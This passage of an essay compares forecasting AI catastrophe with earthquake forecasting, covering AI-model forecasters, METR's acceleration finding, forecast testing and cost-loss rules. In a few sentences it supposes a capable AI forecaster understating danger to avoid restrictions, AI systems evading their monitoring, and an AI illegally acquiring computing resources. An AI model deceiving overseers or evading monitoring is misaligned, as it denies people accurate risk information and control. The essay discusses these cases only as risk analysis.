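OpenAI and Anthropic made all four of AIRO's models, and the forecasts are in large part about their products. The launch figures show no obvious favouritism, since the highest forecast for 2050 came from an OpenAI model and the lowest from an Anthropic one. But the companies decide how to train their models, and training affects the models' answers about AI risk.

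Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models mostly reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

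The 10% is not comparable with AIRO's figures, because the question behind it had no deadline and included disempowerment. AIRO's models also have web access, which Kauk's did not, so they can retrieve experts' published estimates, and possibly AIRO's own.

In Kauk's data, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher probabilities. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This could complicate AIRO's updates. When a company releases a model with a record score, AIRO's measure of capability rises and the new model joins the forecasters. If the median then rises, AI may have become more dangerous, or a more pessimistic model may simply have replaced another. The institute could separate the two effects by running the old and new groups of forecasters side by side for a few weeks.

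The same model can produce a different answer when prompted again. In Kauk's study, differences between models and their settings accounted for a little over half of the variation between single answers. The rest was variation from one run to the next, although averages of five runs were much steadier. Small weekly changes in an automated forecast may therefore reflect only this run-to-run variation.

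### When the pace of progress changes

A process is stationary if its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. ETAS probabilities change every day, but seismologists assume that the model's constants stay the same, so they can fit it to old earthquakes and use it on new ones. AI development is not stationary. The same incident or test score may imply a different level of danger in 2027 than it did in 2024, because the systems and their uses have changed.

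The pace of change can shift within months. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

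METR tentatively guesses that AI's contribution to the research explains about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. The finding is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for the whole industry, and for coding problems than for open-ended work.

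Faster progress could bring the danger sooner and also increase it. If each step in capability brings a fixed amount of danger, doubling the pace would double the yearly hazard without changing the total. The 6% risk that AIRO estimated by the end of 2050 would then be reached in late 2038. But LEAP's forecasters thought that speed also leaves less time to prepare, in which case each step becomes more dangerous and the total rises too. AIRO's September estimates may already include some acceleration, so simply doubling their rates would be wrong.

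The acceleration could also continue. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with no extra computing power, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

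Cotra warns that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That assumes there are no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

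Forecasters have generally underestimated the speed of AI progress. Scott Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems that year. AI solved one in November. Errors like this carry over into any estimate of catastrophe that relies on forecasts of AI capabilities.

### Evidence the public cannot see

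Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

The company knows more than the public partly because it has models it hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models' scores could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Anyone estimating hazard from public scores will therefore learn of a change late. AIRO's models have the same problem because they do their research on the web.

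Even people who had seen the private evidence could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its warning thresholds. Under the company's safety policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

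Seismologists do not have this problem with natural earthquakes, because no company owns the fault and instruments run by different countries record the same shaking. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. Publishing the evidence would improve the hazard estimate, but it might also raise the hazard if it helped competitors build powerful systems faster.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

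The people whose decisions determine the danger from AI can read a forecast and change what they do, and so can AI systems. Sometimes their reactions would make any single published probability wrong. Earthquake forecasts don't have this problem because faults don't react to them.

Suppose governments will restrict AI development only if the official chance of a catastrophe is at least 5%, and the true chance is 6% without restrictions and 2% with them. If forecasters publish a figure of 5% or more, such as 6%, governments act and the chance falls to 2%. If they publish a lower figure, such as 2%, governments do nothing and the chance stays at 6%, so no single figure they publish can be correct.

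A gradual response is easier to handle. If each percentage point in the published figure prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a point, then publishing 4% lowers the risk from 6% to 4%, and the forecast is correct. But forecasters would need to know how strongly governments respond. They could avoid the problem in both cases by publishing a probability for each course of action, 6% without restrictions and 2% with them.

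Existing forecasts usually contain unstated guesses about how people will respond to AI hazards. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count under the survey's rules because the models were already public, but it showed how quickly a government can act. Some LEAP forecasters also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

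Other reactions could raise the danger. A company that learns its rival is accelerating may cut safety testing to keep up. A detailed assessment of which attacks AI makes easier could help criminals choose one. A capable AI system that wanted to avoid restrictions would have a reason to understate the danger in its forecasts. AIRO's median limits how far one such system could move the result, but it would protect much less against two with the same motive.

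Publishing a number may also change very little. *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley* describes a 2018 study in which Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu gave 750 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area different probabilities of a major earthquake. The residents' intentions to prepare were about the same whether the figure was 20% or 70%. Households are a poor model for governments and AI companies, which employ people to read forecasts, but the study is a reason not to assume that a higher figure leads to more precautions.

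### Earthquakes that people cause

According to the same essay, the comparison between earthquakes and AI fails because people did not create the danger of earthquakes and cannot increase it. That is true of the faults under San Francisco, but people have caused thousands of earthquakes elsewhere. Pumping fluid into rock can raise the pressure inside a fault, which makes it easier for the two sides to slip. Removing gas can make the rock compact and put stress on nearby faults. These induced earthquakes are a closer comparison for AI than natural ones.

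Oil and gas companies in Oklahoma caused earthquakes by injecting huge amounts of waste water into deep wells. The number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more rose from about two a year before 2009 to roughly 900 in 2015. A hazard map based on the long-term average was useless there, and nobody could know how much water companies would inject over the next 50 years. So in 2016 the US Geological Survey began publishing one-year hazard forecasts for the central and eastern United States that included induced earthquakes. It assumed that the coming year would resemble the recent past. The number of earthquakes in Oklahoma fell after regulators limited injection and low oil prices reduced drilling.

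AI forecasters could use the short period for the same reason. A one-year forecast requires far fewer guesses about what companies and governments will do than a forecast for 2100, and when the year ends, forecasters can make a new forecast from the conditions at that point.

The earthquake hazard at the Groningen gas field in the northern Netherlands depended on how much gas the operator extracted. *Exploring seismic hazard in the Groningen gas field using adaptive kernel smoothing* (2022) describes how a magnitude 3.6 earthquake near Huizinge in August 2012 led the public to demand lower production. The government passed laws to phase out extraction, and by 2020 production was below 8 billion cubic metres. An earlier study by the same researchers compared earthquakes with recent and cumulative production and concluded that lower production leads to fewer earthquakes.

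Analysts can turn this relationship into a hazard estimate for any production plan. They first calculate how the plan would change the gas pressure across the field, then how that would change the earthquake rate, and then how strongly the earthquakes would shake the towns above. *Incorporation of NAMs dynamic reservoir model into Cox rate-and-state model* (2024) connects the first two steps, using the pressure model of the field's operator, NAM. In a Cox model, earthquakes occur randomly at a rate that is itself uncertain. Repeating the calculation for several plans gives the government a hazard map for each.

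Each map is explicitly about one production plan, so it does not become wrong when people act on it. If the government sees the maps and chooses lower production, the map for higher production can still be correct. An AI assessment could likewise give one hazard curve for continued competition between companies and another for an agreed limit on capabilities. AIRO's launch paper includes some preliminary forecasts for different policies.

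Groningen's analysts had pressure measurements and hundreds of recorded earthquakes from the same field, so they could estimate how the earthquakes depended on pressure. Nobody can yet calculate how an AI policy would change the chance of a catastrophe, so AIRO and LEAP have to rely on judgment.

A change of plan also takes time to reduce a hazard. Gas production at Groningen ended in October 2023, but small earthquakes have continued as the pressure evens out underground. Similarly, if governments stopped all AI development tomorrow, people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

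## How forecasts of rare events are tested

Showing that 1% forecasts of an earthquake are wrong takes many forecasts, because a single one is compatible with both an earthquake and a quiet week. If a seismologist gives a 1% chance on 10,000 occasions and 400 earthquakes follow instead of about 100, the forecasts were too low. The test also needs enough earthquakes, and rules that stop anybody from changing the forecasts afterwards.

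### Fixing the forecasts in advance

Seismologists have run these tests since 2007 through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). By 2018 its testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe were testing more than 400 models and versions of models. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) explains that CSEP's founders distrusted retrospective tests, in which modellers check a model against earthquakes that have already happened. Modellers who know what happened may build that knowledge into the model without noticing.

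Before a CSEP experiment starts, participants agree on the region, the grid of cells that divides it, the magnitudes, the period, and the official earthquake catalogue and statistics that will be used to test the forecasts. Each model must give an expected number of earthquakes for every cell and magnitude band. If the forecasts change daily, the modellers give their software to the testing centre, which runs it.

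The number test compares the number of events forecast with the number observed. In one Italian test, a model forecast about 7.6 earthquakes and 14 occurred. If 7.6 had been the true average and earthquakes were independent, 14 or more would occur about 2% of the time. The model passed because the testers had set the limit at 1%.

For the location test, testers use the model to simulate thousands of sets of earthquakes and calculate how likely each set is under the model. The model fails if the real earthquakes are less likely than 99% of the simulated sets, because that means too many earthquakes struck where it gave low rates. The magnitude test works the same way.

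Two models can pass all three tests although one is much better. To compare model A with model B, testers calculate the information gain per earthquake:

I = (1/N) × Σᵢ ln(Aᵢ/Bᵢ) − (N_A − N_B)/N

N is the number of earthquakes that occurred. Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the rates the two models gave for the place and time of earthquake i, and N_A and N_B are the total numbers they forecast. Giving higher rates where earthquakes occur raises model A's score, but forecasting more earthquakes in total lowers it. Suppose B forecasts 100 earthquakes and 100 occur. If A doubles all of B's rates, the first term is ln 2, or 0.69, but the second subtracts 1, so A scores 0.31 lower than B.

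### The Italian experiment

CSEP's Italian experiment began on 1 August 2009, less than four months after the L'Aquila earthquake. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018) reported its first five years of results in *Seismological Research Letters*. Modellers entered 19 five-year forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, as well as three models that issued forecasts every three months and four that issued them daily, both for magnitude 3.95 or more. The benchmark was the set of earthquake rates behind the official 2004 hazard map, adjusted to include aftershocks.

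In those five years Italy had 97 earthquakes above the lower threshold and 14 above the higher one. Many belonged to a 2012 sequence that killed 27 people in Emilia, a northern region with a low long-term earthquake rate.

| Daily model | Earthquakes forecast for each one that occurred | Location test | Information gain per earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS_LM | 1.14 | passed | 3.0 |
| STEP_NG | 0.86 | failed | 1.1 |
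| STEP_LG | 1.24 | failed | 1.1 |
| ETES | 342 | failed | −333 |

A gain of 3.0 means ETAS_LM typically gave a rate roughly 20 times as high as the map's at the places and times where earthquakes struck. It gained most when the Emilia sequence began, because the map's rates could not change in response. The two STEP models also forecast aftershocks, but over too small an area.

ETES is a version of ETAS, and its very poor result came from a bug. Its developers corrected the software during the Emilia sequence, and the new version seemed to do well both in that sequence and in the central Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017. CSEP still scored the original, because otherwise any modeller could fix a model after seeing which earthquakes it had missed.

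All three of the three-month models failed the location test. The Emilia sequence began near the end of a forecasting period, so their forecasts could not take it into account.

The five-year results are harder to interpret. All 19 forecasts were too low, but ten of the 14 earthquakes came from Emilia, and five of those fell in a single cell. The adjusted rates from the official map forecast about 12 earthquakes, close to the actual total, but failed the location test. The best forecasts used known faults or centuries of historical records, while most of those based only on recent instrument records did badly. Taroni and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from 14 earthquakes, most of them related. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found that the rankings were stable after ten years. Models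 that used more than a century of records and information about faults still performed best, though none described the clustering adequately.

A larger test in California shows how much a result can depend on the test's assumptions. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* compared 51,625 daily forecasts with 597 earthquakes over 11 years. Only two of the 21 main models passed a test of the total number of earthquakes that treated them as independent. All but one passed when the test allowed for clustering, which widens the range of plausible totals. However, every model's forecast was too low on the days when four major bursts of activity began.

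### Testing the forecasts issued after L'Aquila

The national geophysics institute's daily forecasts after the L'Aquila earthquake were also a prospective test. Marzocchi and Lombardi (2009), in *Real-time forecasting following a damaging earthquake*, report that the forecasts, made with an ETAS-type clustering model, fitted the first month of aftershocks well. This was good evidence that the model could forecast aftershocks, but the test began after the main shock, so it couldn't show how well anyone would have forecast that shock.

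The institute's later system, which forecasts the coming week, has been tested for longer. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's forecasts for 8,993 cells with the 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in those cells between January 2013 and May 2020. The forecasts were too low overall, mostly during the sequence that began near Amatrice in August 2016. For some hours after a strong earthquake, the catalogue misses many small aftershocks, so the model has too little data. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when the testers left out one day of data after each of the six strongest earthquakes.

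Spassiani and colleagues also converted the probabilities into alarms, raised whenever a cell's probability reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01% a week, alarms would have covered about 5% of all cells and weeks and about 80% of the earthquakes. With a threshold of 0.0028%, they would have covered 24% of cells and weeks and 95% of the earthquakes. At the lower threshold, 1,702 alarms would have been correct and about 7.4 million false, counting overlapping weeks separately. The forecasts clearly contain information about where and when earthquakes will strike, but almost every alarm based on them would be false.

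In 2023 the public still had no access to the system. Spassiani and colleagues blame Italian law, which leaves scientists' responsibilities unclear. Scientists have taken this uncertainty seriously since the L'Aquila trial.

### Why earthquakes can be tested

Seismologists can run these tests because moderate earthquakes are common. For each earthquake of magnitude 6 or more, a region has about a hundred of magnitude 4 or more, and ETAS uses the same formula for all of them. If the model forecasts moderate earthquakes poorly, seismologists therefore have reason to doubt its forecasts of large ones.

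Researchers can also test forecasts sooner by combining regions. If an earthquake happens once in 1,000 years in each of 100 similar regions, one should happen somewhere about every ten years. After only two years of testing, a worldwide model that combines past earthquakes with measurements of how the ground is deforming had outperformed forecasts based on either alone.

Schorlemmer and colleagues say that testing ideas about the largest earthquakes in any one region may take decades or centuries. An estimate of the largest earthquake a fault can produce is hard to test, and a test of the hazard at one site has very little statistical power. When seismologists rely on their models for the rarest earthquakes, they assume that what holds for moderate earthquakes also holds for the rarest ones.

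### 256 years without a catastrophe

Someone who wants to test a forecast of AI extinction can only count the years in which it doesn't happen. Suppose one person puts the hazard rate at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. If the rate is constant, the chance of getting through T years is exp(−0.001T) according to the first and exp(−0.01T) according to the second. The ratio of these chances measures how strongly T quiet years favour the lower rate:

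exp(−0.001T) / exp(−0.01T) = exp(0.009T)

The ratio reaches 10 when T is ln(10)/0.009, or about 256 years. After ten years without an event it is only 1.09, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would give the lower one a probability of 52%.

It takes less time to distinguish forecasts that differ more. About 33 years without a catastrophe would favour an annual rate of 0.1% by a factor of ten over the 7.1% implied by a 30% chance in five years.

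If the event were an earthquake, seismologists could get the same evidence from 256 similar regions in one year. A single earthquake would immediately favour the higher rate by a factor of ten. But only one world is developing AI, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. The hazard rate also will not stay the same for 256 years while AI systems change every few months.

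### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these estimates. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they don't want forecasters to stop publishing. But they object to using the forecasts to justify restrictions on AI, such as limits on releasing models openly. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that no forecaster of AI extinction can supply any.

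An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's accident risk by pointing to similar drivers. Such a group of comparable cases is called a reference class. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

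A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Scientists also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

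Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

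These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If all the questions were about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If somebody gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. Forecasters could therefore test for this habit by asking many more questions about rare events, as CSEP does when it tests low daily probabilities in thousands of cells.

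A forecaster who does well on volcanic eruptions and bank failures may still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is not a good reason to believe the announcement.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. They acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but don't list those reasons because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

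A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. This is a good objection because continuing without restrictions is also a decision, and people exposed to the danger could ask developers to justify it.

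Another reader pointed out that the probability of extinction from AI, unlike that of an asteroid impact, has no natural baseline without human action, because people create AI and companies make it more controllable as part of making it useful. The reader thought this made the whole approach useless. Publishing a separate probability for each policy, as analysts did for production plans at Groningen, would remove the confusion about the baseline, but it would not solve the lack of data.

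Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against probabilities given without reasoning. A risk model with published steps gives people reasoning they can accept or reject, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. They are right that nobody should restrict AI merely because an expert put the risk of catastrophe at 10%.

### When reasonable people start from different frameworks

More evidence doesn't always bring people's estimates closer together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value given the evidence. It argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, unlike the chance of an asteroid impact, where new measurements of the orbit push everybody towards the same answer.

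Under Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and another at 2%, and a quiet year is 1.1 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. After a quiet year, the first estimate falls to about 48% and the second to about 1.8%. If both views predict a quiet year equally well, the ratio is 1 and neither estimate changes.

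People may also read the same evidence in opposite ways. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a company releasing a model that finds many unknown software flaws. Someone who expects AI to escape human control may become more worried because they see abilities growing faster than safeguards, while someone else may become less worried because they see a warning that will make governments act in time. More news of this kind can widen their disagreement.

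A vague definition also makes a forecast harder to test. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite record could establish that the loss was permanent, since humanity might still recover later. Two forecasters who turn this definition into something measurable will probably choose different events. A death toll with a deadline, such as AIRO's, avoids these problems.

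The essay supports these points with proofs about ideal reasoners. Each reasoner writes theories in its own programming language and gives shorter ones a higher starting probability. The proofs show that there is a limit to how far two such reasoners can differ, but nobody knows how to measure that limit for real people.

Its claim that a thousand years of safe AI would do nothing to reduce the disagreement is also too strong. If the annual risk is constant, a thousand years without a disaster are about 8,000 times more likely at 0.1% a year than at 1%. The claim holds only if the pessimist expects no disaster until something new happens, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Many pessimists do expect this, so the argument applies to the people who disagree most.

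### What forecasters' track records show

Forecasters have track records on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI models and people on events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The best systems usually add specialized forecasting software to a language model. Scott Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

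This is good evidence that AI models can forecast elections, economic figures and other events with many precedents. It gives some reason to take AIRO more seriously than a random guess, but no AI catastrophe has occurred among the events ForecastBench asks about.

The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament addressed such dangers directly. Over several months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities for 59 questions and tried to persuade one another. Because the answers to the long-range questions might not be known until 2100, the institute rewarded participants on those questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

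| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few forecasters changed their minds after months of argument. If the rates are constant, about 6,700 years would have to pass without an extinction before the evidence favoured the superforecasters' median over the experts' by a factor of ten. The wording of a question can also affect the forecast more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% with one wording and about 1 in 15 million with another.

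The tournament's short-range questions have started to come due. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. OpenAI had probably spent about $60 million on GPT-4 by early 2023. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute reviewed the questions that had come due by 2025, it found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

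Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 32% by the end of 2026, was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of around 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow.

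Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who uses these estimates at all to trust forecasting experts over AI experts. Todd's results are evidence against that advice for questions about AI progress. But his scoring is informal, and many of the misses have the same cause, a faster trend that began in 2024, so they are not independent, like the ten related earthquakes in Emilia. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on economic growth or employment.

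A mistake about the speed of progress can still affect an estimate of catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that AI as capable as people, or powerful enough to transform the economy, would arrive by 2070. Anyone who now expects such AI sooner than their estimate assumed should probably raise the estimate. The estimate also depends on the chance that people die once such systems exist, which none of the resolved questions tested.

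### Intermediate steps, smaller harms and near misses

Researchers can test parts of a forecast when they can't test the whole. CSEP has done this with the equations that seismologists use to estimate shaking. In Italy, a worldwide equation did about as well as the best local one, and some newer local equations were no better than older ones despite using more data. Uplift studies can similarly check one step of an AI risk model.

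The February essay recommends agreeing in advance on precursors, events that would have to come before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own. People with opposing views would have to agree beforehand which way such an event should move their estimates. Suppose pessimists expect it at a rate of 20% a year and optimists at 2%. About 13 years without one would favour the optimists by a factor of ten, whereas the earlier example required 256 years. One occurrence would favour the pessimists by the same factor. The test would not show how often the precursor leads to a catastrophe, and some catastrophes might come without it.

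Smaller harms happen more often, but many of the ones that forecasters ask about are still too rare to test forecasts within a few years. LEAP's experts gave one smaller disaster a 62% chance by 2050, which implies a rate of only about 4% a year. It would take about 65 years without such a disaster for the evidence to favour a rate ten times lower by ten to one. A useful test within a few years would need harms that happen at least every few months, such as frauds or disruptive cyberattacks above a fixed cost. But ERRORQUAKE failed to predict severe errors from easy questions, which is a reason not to extrapolate from forecasts of these frequent harms to forecasts of extinction.

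Near misses can show that some estimates are probably too high. Suppose an expert believes that one in every 100 cases in which an AI system evades its monitoring will end in disaster. If that were right, the chance of 500 cases passing without a disaster would be under 1%, so if this happened, the estimate would probably be too high. If the expert had said one in 10,000, 500 cases without a disaster would be likely and so would barely test the estimate.

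The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and equally dangerous. If a weak system evades its monitoring 500 times, we learn little about what a much stronger one would do on its first attempt. Companies would also have to define near misses before counting them and report every case, because a rising count could mean only that they had started looking harder.

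## How low probabilities are turned into decisions

Seismologists might need eight years to distinguish a daily earthquake probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero, but officials who receive such a forecast have to decide the same day whether to act on it.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting something costs C, and that without protection an earthquake would cause a larger loss, L. Someone who protects pays C whether or not the earthquake comes. Someone who doesn't pays L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages P × L, where P is the probability of the earthquake. Protection is cheaper on average when C is less than P × L, or

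P > C/L

Jordan and colleagues offer this rule as a starting point for officials. L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. For example, Douglas and Azarbakht (2020) point out in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that evacuating a town saves the people but not the buildings.

Suppose an earthquake swarm has raised the chance of strong shaking in a town to 0.5% for the coming week. A shopkeeper could take down a heavy sign hanging over the pavement. Douglas and Azarbakht put the cost at $20 for an hour's work. They value a life at $1 million and assume a 1% chance that the falling sign would kill somebody, so L is $10,000. The mayor could also evacuate the residents, which might cost $500 per person per day. If strong shaking would kill one resident in a hundred, L is again $10,000 per person.

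| | Taking down the sign | Evacuating one resident for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $20 | $3,500 |
| Loss prevented if the shaking comes (L) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Act if the probability is above (C/L) | 0.2% | 35% |
| Average saving at a probability of 0.5% | $50 | $50 |

The shopkeeper should act and the mayor should not. Both have the same forecast and could prevent the same loss, but evacuation costs 175 times as much as the shopkeeper's precaution.

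The rule requires putting a price on a human life, which many people find offensive. Woo (2017) replies in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that a public hospital already sets such a price when it refuses to buy an extremely expensive drug. Jordan and colleagues add that officials risk their credibility, because the public may later call an evacuation an overreaction.

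Woo thinks the inputs P and L/C could each be too high or too low by a factor of ten. If those are roughly 95% ranges and the errors are independent, the shopkeeper can be only about 70% sure that taking down the sign is worthwhile. To be 95% sure, he would need an expected saving of about 15 times the cost. Woo suggests colour-coded advice that shows how confident officials can be that each action will save more than it costs.

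Officials can avoid improvising by setting thresholds in advance. California has had four alert levels for the southern San Andreas fault since 1991, based on the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within three days. The lowest level starts at 0.1% and the highest at 25%. By 2011 the probability had passed 5% only twice and never reached 25%.

### Would evacuating L'Aquila have been worthwhile?

Marzocchi and Woo (2009) combined eruption probabilities with cost-benefit analysis for the volcanoes around Naples. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) applied a similar approach to L'Aquila. *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*, by Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, describes the calculation, which used standard aftershock statistics and the tremors since January to estimate the danger late on 5 April 2009, a few hours before the earthquake.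 It compared the cost of evacuating the two weakest classes of building with the value of the lives saved. Evacuation was set at €500 per person per day, to cover lost work, closed businesses, food and lodging, and each life saved at €1 million.

At those prices, evacuation is worthwhile only for people whose own chance of dying that day is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. At 100 times the long-term rate, the chance of the earthquake that day would have been about 0.03%, so evacuation would not have been worthwhile even for people certain to die if the earthquake struck. Van Stiphout and colleagues concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

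This result applies to an official evacuation, but a family could sleep in its car for far less than €500 a person. If the earthquake had a one-in-ten chance of killing them in their house, a night outdoors would have been worth about €30 per person at the same value of life. Many people would accept a cold night for that. So the families who slept outside were not being irrational, and officials could have told them so without evacuating anyone.

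*Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) reached a different conclusion by using another signal. In the last week before the earthquake, the share of larger tremors rose, which lowered b in the Gutenberg-Richter law from 1.0 to 0.66. The catalogue started at magnitude 1.3, five units below the magnitude 6.3 earthquake. Over five units, a drop of 0.34 in b multiplies the expected number of earthquakes of that size by 10^(0.34 × 5), or about 50.

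| Method | Chance of magnitude 6.3 or more in a day, just before the earthquake |
|---|---|
| long-term average (once in about 1,200 years) | 0.0002% |
| two versions of ETAS | 0.005% and 0.01% |
| recent rate of tremors, with b fixed at 1.0 | 0.01% |
| recent rate of tremors, with recent b | 0.45% |

Calculated with the recent b-value, the risk passed the threshold for evacuating the weakest buildings, such as those of dry stone or clay, three days before the earthquake. But this calculation put the cost of evacuation at $50 per person per day, about a tenth of the €500 used in the earlier one.

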